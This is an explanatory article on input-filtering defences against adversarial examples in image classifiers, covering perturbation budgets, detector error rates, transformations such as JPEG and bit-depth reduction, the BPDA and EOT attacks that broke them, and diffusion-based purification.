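# Pre-processing, quarantine and discard as defences against adversarial examples, and how their success is measured

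## What an adversarial example is and what a filter in front of a model can do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known examples are altered photographs that look normal to a person but that an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes) puts in the wrong class. Attackers can also alter text and software. A spammer can swap words until a message passes the spam filter, and a malware author can edit a program until a scanner rates it harmless.

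*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Christian Szegedy and co-workers with first noticing the effect in image classifiers, and researchers have proposed defences ever since. Some defences change the model, while others leave it unchanged and act on its inputs. Some input filters compress or smooth every input, or rebuild it with a second model, which is usually called pre-processing. Others score each input and hold back the suspicious ones. Discard means dropping a flagged input without giving it a model output, and quarantine means holding it for further checks. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, sorts all defences into eight families, and input filters fall mostly under two of them, transformation-based and detection-based.

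Deployed multimodal models, which take both images and text, are still vulnerable to adversarial images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates between 22% and 100% across six models. According to the paper, proposed defences either fail quickly against attackers who design around them or cover only a narrow set of attacks.

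### A budget for the attacker

A digital colour image is a table of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels and so has 3,072 numbers. Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most 8, so that a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and therefore write this limit as ε = 8/255, about 3.1% of the full range. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance measure. At 4/255 the largest change is 1.6% of the range. At 1/255, as Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) note in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, each value can only go down by one, stay the same or go up by one.

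*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the natural input, D is a distance and ε is the largest distance allowed. Many papers also require the model to have classified x correctly, since otherwise its ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

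The distance has to be named because the same ε means different things under different distances. Two are in common use for images:

- ℓ∞ (x, x′) = max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, the largest change to any single number;
- ℓ2 (x, x′) = √ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up all the changes.

If the attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers by the full 8 steps, the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255, or 0.031, and the ℓ2 distance is √3,072 × 0.031, or about 1.74. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of hardened image models with ordinary ones, lists the usual budgets as 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The shifted image is therefore within the CIFAR-10 budget for ℓ∞ but has more than three times the ℓ2 distance allowed. An image with one colour value moved by 127 steps is within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds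 the ℓ∞ budget, so a defence that holds under one distance can fail under the other.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither distance exactly matches human eyesight. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call bounded changes a highly limited model of real threats. In malware detection, for instance, an attacker can rewrite any amount of the program as long as it still does its damage. They still defend the limit, arguing that it gives researchers something precise to test and that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

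Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a change of 3% can matter because the effects of many small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n numbers by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though each number still changes by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, it is about 96 times the average size of a weight. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they changed the class that GoogLeNet gave to a photograph with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

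### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights, and can compute how a small change to each pixel affects the output. In a query attack he sees only the outputs, so he sends many variants of an input and keeps the changes that help. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guidance page from a software-security organisation, estimates that an attacker with no knowledge of the model typically needs thousands of queries, and one with full knowledge about a tenth as many. A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, because the attacker prepares the input on a similar model of his own and relies on the two models sharing the same weakness. A filter built to spot a search in progress therefore cannot detect a transfer attack.

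An attack can be targeted, meaning the attacker wants one particular wrong output, or untargeted, meaning any wrong output is a success.

An attacker may know the model without knowing the defence, and published results often blur this distinction. A static attack is computed without taking the defence into account, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for a vision-language model, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. The attacker in the paper's main threat model has the model's weights and gradients, so the attack is white-box. But he optimises the image only to change the model's classification, without considering the detector, so the attack is also static. The paper examines adaptive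 attacks separately, and those results matter more to anyone deciding whether to rely on the detector.

A defence's results against static and adaptive attacks can differ widely. Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a model on the softened outputs of a first copy, cut the success rate of the attacks then in circulation from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote three new attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. Distillation changes the model instead of filtering its inputs, but filters are vulnerable in the same way. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider tests against static attacks "of very limited utility", useful mainly for showing that a defence fails even against those attacks.

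Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that an operator should not rely on keeping the filter secret for security. They follow the principle from cryptography that a defence should assume the attacker knows the method, and keep secret only something like a key. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker who queries the system must be unable to work it out. Random noise drawn afresh for every input meets these requirements, but a single fixed noise vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by comparing expected with observed outputs and then subtract it.

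### From input to action

In a filtered system, a transformation such as compression first changes the input slightly. A detector then scores the input and flags it if the score is above a threshold, and a decision step passes it on or holds it back. The model computes an output for any input it receives, and something acts on that output. For example, a car brakes, a platform publishes a picture, or a bank releases a payment. Real systems leave out some of these steps or reorder them. OWASP describes detectors that run before the model and others that run alongside it, using signals from its inner layers. It also describes a scheme that runs the model on both the original input and a distorted copy, and treats a large difference between the two outputs as a sign of attack. In all of these designs the action comes last, and an attack must be flagged before then to be blocked. A flag raised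 after a payment has gone out may still help an investigator.

An adversarial input that enters such a system can meet one of four fates:

- it fails by itself, because the model would have given the right output even without the filter;
- the transformation repairs it, so that the model now gives the right output;
- the detector flags it, and the operator discards or quarantines it;
- it gets through, and the model gives the wrong output.

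Adversarial examples often fail without a filter, especially in transfer attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial images of handwritten digits on an ordinary network and gave them to a second network that they had trained to resist such images. The second network misclassified 19.6% of them. The rest failed with no filter in place, so a success rate that counts such failures as the filter's work overstates how well the filter performs.

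The filter also processes benign inputs. The detector may wrongly flag them, or the transformation may blur away a detail that the model needs.

### Counting the errors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 adversarial images and 100 of 10,000 benign ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

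The false positive rate is more reliable than the true positive rate, because an operator can measure it beforehand on ordinary traffic and it should hold for as long as that traffic stays much the same. The true positive rate depends on what the attacker sends. A rate of 90% means that the filter caught 90% of a particular set of attacks, and the next attacker may use different ones. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so an operator cannot work out from these two rates alone how many of today's flagged inputs are real attacks.

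The standard measure for the model itself is robust accuracy, the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. There are too many perturbations to check them all. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take 17 values, so the number of allowed versions of one picture has about 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack can only lower the published figure, which is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

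The leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021 on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, classified 92.23% of clean test images correctly. When each pixel value could be changed by up to 8 steps out of 255 (ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞), its accuracy fell to 66.58% against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, and to 66.56% once the model's developers had added a further attack. These small changes made it misclassify about another quarter of the test set. The same CIFAR-10 list has since grown to 98 hardened models, published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench*.

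Leaderboards of this kind can mislead readers about filters. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that AutoAttack at 8/255 distorts images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. The paper was criticising the benchmark, but its objection also implies that a new detector that flags almost every AutoAttack image may have passed an easy test.

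### Why operators put the defence in front

The main alternative to a filter is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained networks against attacks with fixed budgets, 0.3 for the digits and 8 steps for CIFAR-10, and found that protection extended about as far as the budget. The digit network's accuracy held up to 0.3 and dropped sharply soon after. The drawbacks OWASP lists include a large training overhead, which scales poorly with the size of the model and its inputs, and uncertain protection against new kinds of attack.

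Certified defences replace testing by attack with a proof that, for a given input, no change within ε alters the class. The proof gives a lower bound on robustness that no later attack can overturn, though it covers only the stated distance and budget. Carlini and Wagner called this approach sound but substantially harder to carry out, and when they wrote, every attempt had needed approximations.

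A company that has bought a finished model usually cannot retrain it and may not have the access that a proof requires, but it can still put a filter in front of the model. The filter can be small. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep their vision-language model frozen and train only a small network on measurements of how the model responds to an image. Their design needs the model's internal representation of each image, so it suits a model that the operator runs better than one behind a seller's interface. Simple transformations such as JPEG compression require no access to the model, but they distort every input and so can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. According to OWASP, a defence that applies a random selection of transformations to each input can lower accuracy so much that the operator has to retrain the model with the transformations in place, which cancels the advantage of avoiding retraining.

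## Transforming every input before the model sees it

The simplest filter alters every image slightly before it reaches the model, by rounding its pixel values or by smoothing, compressing or shifting it. An attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values, so a small change to them may stop the attack from working while leaving the object in the image recognisable. For an input x, a model f and a transformation g, the operator runs f(g(x)) instead of f(x), where g(x) looks much like x.

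### Rounding, smoothing and compression

Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels instead of the usual 256 (8 bits). In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) compared five transformations, including bit-depth reduction to 3 bits. If the eight remaining levels are evenly spaced, they are 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255.

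At the usual budget of 8 steps, an attacker can move a pixel at 110 to anywhere from 102 to 118. Rounding to 3 bits turns all of those values into 109, so the perturbation disappears. A pixel at 120 also rounds to 109, but the attacker can push it to 128, which rounds to 146, so rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 37. Of the 256 possible pixel values, 112 are close enough to a boundary for the attacker to change the rounded value. At 4 bits, the levels are 17 steps apart and the number rises to 240. Coarser rounding therefore leaves fewer values that the attacker can exploit, but it also removes more detail from the picture.

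A median filter replaces each pixel's value with the median of its neighbourhood. If a 3 × 3 window holds 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 103 and 180, the median is 101, so a lone bright pixel of 180 at the centre becomes 101. But if the attacker raises all nine values by 8, the median also rises by 8. Non-local smoothing averages each pixel with others whose surroundings look similar, wherever they are in the picture. It smooths a patch of sky using the rest of the sky, so it blurs edges less than an ordinary blur.

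JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most roughly for the finest ones, so faint, fine-grained changes often round to zero. A quality setting, which Guo and colleagues set to 75 out of 100, controls how roughly it rounds.

### Rebuilding and random changes

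Total-variation minimisation throws away a random part of the image and fills in the gaps. Guo and colleagues kept each value with probability one half and then looked for a new image z that minimises

misfit to the kept pixels + λ · TV(z),

where TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ (0.03 in their tests) sets how strongly the method favours smooth images. Small perturbations add to the total variation without describing anything in the scene, so the reconstruction tends to leave them out. It also flattens some real texture.

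Image quilting discards all the attacker's pixels. Guo and colleagues collected a million 5 × 5 pixel patches from clean training photographs. For each patch of the incoming image, they found the closest matches among these, replaced it with one of them, and cut the overlaps so that the seams did not show. In some tests they chose at random among the ten closest patches.

Random resizing and padding shifts an image's content but leaves it almost intact. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took images 299 pixels wide and high, enlarged each to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, and placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. Guo and colleagues tested a related method, in which the model classifies 30 random crops of the image and the system averages the predictions.

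An operator can also apply several operations in sequence. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and co-workers published in 2019, applies a random series of blurs, noise and colour shifts, typically five or ten per input.

### What the operations cost

In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) measured how much the simpler operations damage benign images. They used 500 images that all three of their models had classified correctly beforehand. The table shows their results for EfficientNetB0, a small classifier for phones and cameras, next to figures from the two older papers.

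| Operation | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit depth, 6 bits | 100% | 89.2% | Mukta and colleagues |
| Bit depth, 4 bits | 100% | 57.0% | Mukta and colleagues |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 100% | 79.4% | Mukta and colleagues |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 | 100% | 55.2% | Mukta and colleagues |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 100% | 91.0% | Mukta and colleagues |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 100% | 80.4% | Mukta and colleagues |
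| Total-variation minimisation, model retrained | about 76% | 66.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| Image quilting, model retrained | about 76% | 69.7% | Guo and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 100% | 97.3% to 99.3% | Xie and colleagues |

The sources use different models and images, so only rows from the same source can be compared directly. Random resizing and padding reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly. Quilting reduces it much more unless the operator retrains the model on quilted images.

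*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), a paper on a newer random defence, gives the accuracy of DeiT-S, an image transformer, on clean images after random chains of transformations. Accuracy was 74.1% after five BaRT operations and 63.5% after ten. With JPEG compression at quality 50, it was 81.0%, so compression that lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy by almost 20 points may have little effect on another model. Operators therefore have to measure the effect on the model they use.

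Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Mukta and colleagues timed bit-depth reduction at 0.02 milliseconds per image and JPEG at 0.74, against 390 or more for the classifier. But pre-processing can have other drawbacks later in the system. *GateDrain* (2026) studies systems in which a small model on a device sends the inputs it is unsure about to a larger model in the cloud. Pre-processing can increase the number of benign inputs sent to the cloud, and the paper's tests count these extra requests as a drawback alongside lost accuracy.

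### The early results

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet with four methods. The simplest was the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and co-workers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient, ∇ₓL, shows how L changes when each pixel value increases slightly. The other three methods repeat this kind of calculation many times. All the attacks were static.

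Without a transformation, the attacks succeeded on nearly all images. When Guo and colleagues applied averaged random crops before the unchanged model, it classified 40% to 60% of the adversarial images correctly, against a ceiling of about 76% on clean ones. Total-variation minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Retraining helped considerably. The best combination (cropping, total-variation minimisation and quilting before a different, retrained model) correctly classified 75.1% of clean images and 70% to 72% of adversarial images that the attacker had prepared on the ordinary ResNet-50.

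Those were transfer attacks. Guo and colleagues then gave the attacker the weights of the retrained networks, but still not the transformation, and accuracy fell to between 31% and 50%, depending on the attack and the defence. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did poorly in this test. Guo and colleagues concluded from this that a strong transformation should be random and hard to differentiate, so that an attacker cannot easily compute a gradient through it. They expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can compute a gradient through it.

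Xie and colleagues tested their method on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner's attack, computed on the undefended model, reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%. When the same adversarial images were randomly resized and padded first, the model classified 96.9% of them correctly. Even enlarging the images by a single pixel, from 330 to 331 on each side, undid most of these attacks. The one-step attack was more effective against the defence, reducing the defended model's accuracy to 52.4% when it could change each pixel value by up to 10 intensity levels.

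They also tried an attacker who knew of the defence and optimised one perturbation against 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Accuracy on Inception-v3 then fell to 62.9% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and to 32.8% under the one-step attack with 10 steps. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible". Combined with an adversarially trained model, the method came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition, and the competition's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), records the same result. The adversarially trained model alone came 56th.

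### Why the gains vanished

A white-box attacker usually computes the gradient to find which direction of change for each pixel raises the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Many transformations break this procedure without making the model any harder to fool. Under 3-bit rounding, for example, raising a pixel from 110 to 111 leaves the rounded value at 109. The gradient of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist at the boundaries where the rounded value jumps. A standard attack therefore stops where it started, although a step from 120 to 128 would have raised the rounded value from 109 to 146.

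Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design denies attackers a useful gradient. They call the gradients "shattered" when an operation such as rounding makes them missing or wrong, and "stochastic" when random changes make each computed gradient valid for only one random draw. Gradients can also vanish or explode in very deep computations, which matters mostly for defences that rebuild the input with a generative model.

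Their answer to shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real transformation when computing the output but swaps in a simple, smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Since g(x) is close to x, the easiest stand-in is to pretend that g changes nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker feeds the rounded value 109 to the model and computes the gradient there. If the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker adds a step to the original value of 120. The rounded value stays at 109 for the next few steps, but when the original value reaches 128, the rounded value jumps to 146. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them. The stand-in must replace the rounding only in the gradient calculation. Athalye and colleagues found that using it to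 compute the output as well made the attack far weaker or useless.

Against random transformations they used expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over the random draws t:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))].

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws a few random versions of the image, computes a gradient for each and averages them. The attacker doesn't have to go through all 12,528 patterns, which makes the attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible practical.

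Athalye and colleagues tested both techniques on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their attacks had to make the model output a particular wrong class, chosen at random, which is harder than causing any mistake. For Guo's transformations, they first reproduced the published result that the strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest budget. They then used EOT to break cropping, BPDA to break bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both to break the two reconstruction methods. Accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0% at that same budget, and the model output the attacker's chosen class every time. Guo and colleagues replied that the defence may hold up better if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process. For Xie's method, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 8 steps, even when an image counted as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten draws.

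The two defences were typical of their year. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh, which used a generative model. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, is also a fixed transformation. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, its developers reported 50% accuracy at 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%, so adding the transformation made the model weaker. Athalye and colleagues suspect that training against the developers' weak attack left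 the model vulnerable to stronger ones.

Obfuscated gradients leave traces in published results. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- one-step attacks do better than repeated ones;
- attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate;
- an attack with no budget limit at all still fails on some images.

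Xie's tables show the first of these. Accuracy on Inception-v3 was 52.4% under the one-step attack and 96.9% under Carlini and Wagner's far more thorough attack. Part of the gap arises because Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest change that works, while the one-step attack uses the full change allowed. Even so, readers in 2017 already had reason to be suspicious of these results.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

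Newer tests on ImageNet agree with the 2018 findings. Guesmi and Shafique combined BPDA and EOT at a budget of 4/255 and attacked four models behind JPEG compression and behind BaRT. Their figures for accuracy under attack are:

| Defence | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, repeated gradient attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG, AutoAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
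| BaRT, repeated gradient attack | 6.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| BaRT, AutoAttack | 0% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

They explain the collapse by what they call gradient consensus. Different random transformations of an image tend to give gradients that point in similar directions, so their average is a good guide for the attacker. For two transformations with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, they measure consensus as the squared cosine of the angle between them:

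Γ = (⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖))².

A value of 1 means the gradients lie along the same line, and 0 means they have nothing in common. DRIFT, their own defence, places four small trainable filters in front of a frozen model and picks one at random for each input. Training keeps the model's answers correct while pushing the filters' gradients apart. Without the part of the training that separates the gradients, ResNet-v2's accuracy was 75.7% under a static attack and 3.7% under an adaptive one. With the full training, its accuracy under the adaptive attack was 53.8%.

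Guesmi and Shafique highlight higher figures, such as 60.2% for ResNet-v2 and 64.2% for ViT-B/16 under BPDA and EOT together. But DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so an attacker does not need to approximate them, and EOT with the true gradients lowered accuracy further, to 53.8% and 56.7%. Most of their tests also averaged only five random draws per step. In a separate test on ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 57.6% with five draws to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty, and at a budget of 8/255 it fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could compute all four gradients at every step instead of sampling.

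Even 38.6% is far above the results for JPEG and BaRT, so the idea may have some merit. But DRIFT's developers ran all of these tests themselves, and some entries in their tables look odd. For instance, ResNet-v2 behind JPEG at quality 50 scores higher under one of the static attacks (62.4%) than with no attack (45.0%). Independent researchers should attack DRIFT before an operator relies on its figures.

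In September 2026, Mukta and colleagues tested whether simple transformations work even against a weak, static attacker on the small models that run in cameras and other edge devices. These models save computation by filtering each channel of the image separately before mixing the results. Earlier studies had mostly used larger networks of other designs. The researchers ran the one-step attack against three models and counted how often each transformation restored the correct label. At the smallest budget, the best transformation repaired 52.2% of adversarial images for ResNet50 (a larger conventional network), 26.0% for the compact MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNetB0. At larger budgets, the repair rate for MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%.

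Across 14 settings on EfficientNetB0, the transformations turned an average of 23% of the correct predictions on clean images into errors and corrected almost none of the predictions on adversarial images. With the 5 × 5 median filter, 44.8% of clean images lost their correct label, and no adversarial image regained its correct label.

Mukta and colleagues go further and describe the adversarial predictions as largely unchanged, which they propose to use for detection. Their figures do not establish this, because they counted only returns to the correct label and would have missed an adversarial image that moved from one wrong class to another. The EfficientNetB0 results also warrant some caution, because the measured image quality stayed at the same very low value whatever the attack or transformation. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal scaling of its inputs, but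 a fault in the test set-up could explain both this and the repair rates, which hardly vary with the size of the perturbation.

### The case for keeping a transformation

Many attackers will not know about the transformation or bother to adapt to it. Early results show that resizing or quilting can stop a large share of static and transferred attacks, and most of these operations need little compute.

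The size of the share depends on how much of the allowed perturbation the attacker uses. In Guesmi and Shafique's static tests on DeiT-S behind JPEG at quality 75, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the model left accuracy at 81.5%, compared with 82.5% on clean images. An ordinary iterative gradient attack, which continues towards the limit of 4/255, left it at 2.7%. When a perturbation only just moves an image across the model's decision boundary, a slight disturbance moves it back. An attacker who continues after the model's first mistake can get through JPEG without knowing it is there.

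Transformations also slow down query attacks. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) studied attackers who see only the final label. They found that a single pre-processing step in front of the classifier made the best such attacks up to seven times less effective. Many systems already apply the steps they tested, such as cropping, resizing, rounding and JPEG compression. These steps hinder the attacks because they turn many different inputs into the same one. For example, an attacker who changes a pixel from 110 to 115 in front of a 3-bit filter wastes a query, because the model receives the same image as before.

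The delay lasts only until the attacker identifies the pre-processing step. Sitawarin and colleagues also built a method that does this from the system's answers with a few hundred queries, after which their attacks worked as well as against a model without pre-processing. Those queries add little to the thousands that such an attack typically takes.

A transformation can give the attacker something new to exploit. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a query attack that combines weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the step that shrinks large images to the model's input size. Most existing defences for the scaling step were ineffective against it.

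## Rebuilding inputs with a generative model

Purification replaces each input with a version rebuilt by a generative model that has learned from many clean images what such images look like. JPEG compression, by contrast, treats all images the same way, whatever they show. The idea behind purification is that natural images occupy a tiny region, often called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays. A perturbation pushes an image slightly out of that region, to where the classifier had no training data, and the generative model should move it back. The model trains only on clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

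### Autoencoders and GANs

*MagNet* (2017) used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It is trained on clean images to minimise ‖x − AE(x)‖², so it copies ordinary images well and unusual ones badly. If the copying error exceeds a threshold, MagNet rejects the input. Otherwise it passes the copy AE(x) to the classifier in place of x, which should remove any perturbation too small to trigger rejection.

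MagNet's developers claimed that it protects against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoder's weights. Within months, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) rejected that claim. Hiding the weights helps little, because an attacker can train their own autoencoder, build adversarial examples against it, and use them on MagNet. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reported that MagNet was also less effective against attacks that limit the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to the input), even when the attacker did not know the defence was there.

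*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic image. Given an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and classifies G(z). Since the generator has only learned to produce clean-looking images, its closest match should lack the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues partly defeated Defense-GAN in 2018. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which proposed a replacement, Nie, Guo and colleagues reported results for a similar search with a newer GAN. Under an adaptive attack at 16/255, it kept only 10.80% accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether the person in a portrait wears glasses.

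### Diffusion purification step by step

Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to remove random noise from images. To create a new picture, such a model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. DiffPure starts from the incoming image and goes only part of the way into the noise:

1. It adds noise up to a chosen time t\*, on a scale where 0 is the untouched image and 1 is pure noise.
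2. It runs the diffusion model backwards from t\* to 0. Each step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. It passes the result to the ordinary classifier.

The first step has a simple formula:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x + √(1 − α(t\*)) · n.

Here x is the incoming image and n is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every colour value. The factor α(t) falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1. On a common noise schedule, t\* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation equals about 41 of the usual 255 steps. The attacker's perturbation is at most 8 steps, about a fifth of that.

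Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of adversarial and clean images steadily closer together. Enough noise makes the two almost indistinguishable, but it also destroys the content of the image. The amount of noise is set by t\*. If t\* is too small, the perturbation survives, and if it is too large, the diffusion model has to generate much of the image itself and may produce the wrong object.

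They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where γ grows with t\* and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms describe the damage done by noise. The first term is the full size of the perturbation and does not shrink as t\* grows, so this bound explains why too much noise is harmful but does not prove that purification removes anything.

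The best setting therefore has to be found by experiment, and it depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t\* rose, while robust accuracy peaked at a t\* between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack. Lee and Kim (2023) used a stronger attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* and found that robust accuracy kept rising up to 200 of 1,000 noising steps, or t\* = 0.2. An operator who tunes the noise against a weak attack may set it too low.

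### The original results

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 512 test images with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, a standard classifier (WideResNet-28-10) behind DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% and a clean accuracy of 89.02%. The best adversarially trained model of the same size, without extra training data, had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 40.93% with ResNet-50, 44.39% with WideResNet-50-2 and 43.18% with the transformer DeiT-S.

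DiffPure seemed especially good against unfamiliar attacks. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 scored 49.0% against such perturbations, 19.2% against ℓ2 perturbations and 4.8% against attacks that slightly warp the image. With DiffPure, a standard ResNet-50 scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks.

When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a nearly equivalent one that adds no fresh noise, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. If the purifier really moved images back toward clean data, removing the fresh noise should have mattered much less. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) later tested an attacker who can account for the random choices and concluded that these models' robustness comes mostly from randomness and that they have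 little ability to remove perturbations.

### Better gradients and more draws

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker has to compute gradients through every denoising step, which takes more memory as the number of steps grows. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation for the gradient, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead used a shortened reverse process that removes the same total noise in few enough steps to compute the gradients directly. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence.

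On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against a repeated gradient attack that used adjoint gradients, but only 46.84% when the same attack used Lee and Kim's gradients. AutoAttack with Lee and Kim's gradients left it at 63.60%, so the standard benchmark attack was weaker than the repeated attack against this random defence. An adversarially trained model of the same size kept 66.01% against the repeated attack, so DiffPure no longer led adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy with ResNet-50 fell only from 40.93% to 38.71%, but Lee and Kim ran 20 attack steps there instead of 200.

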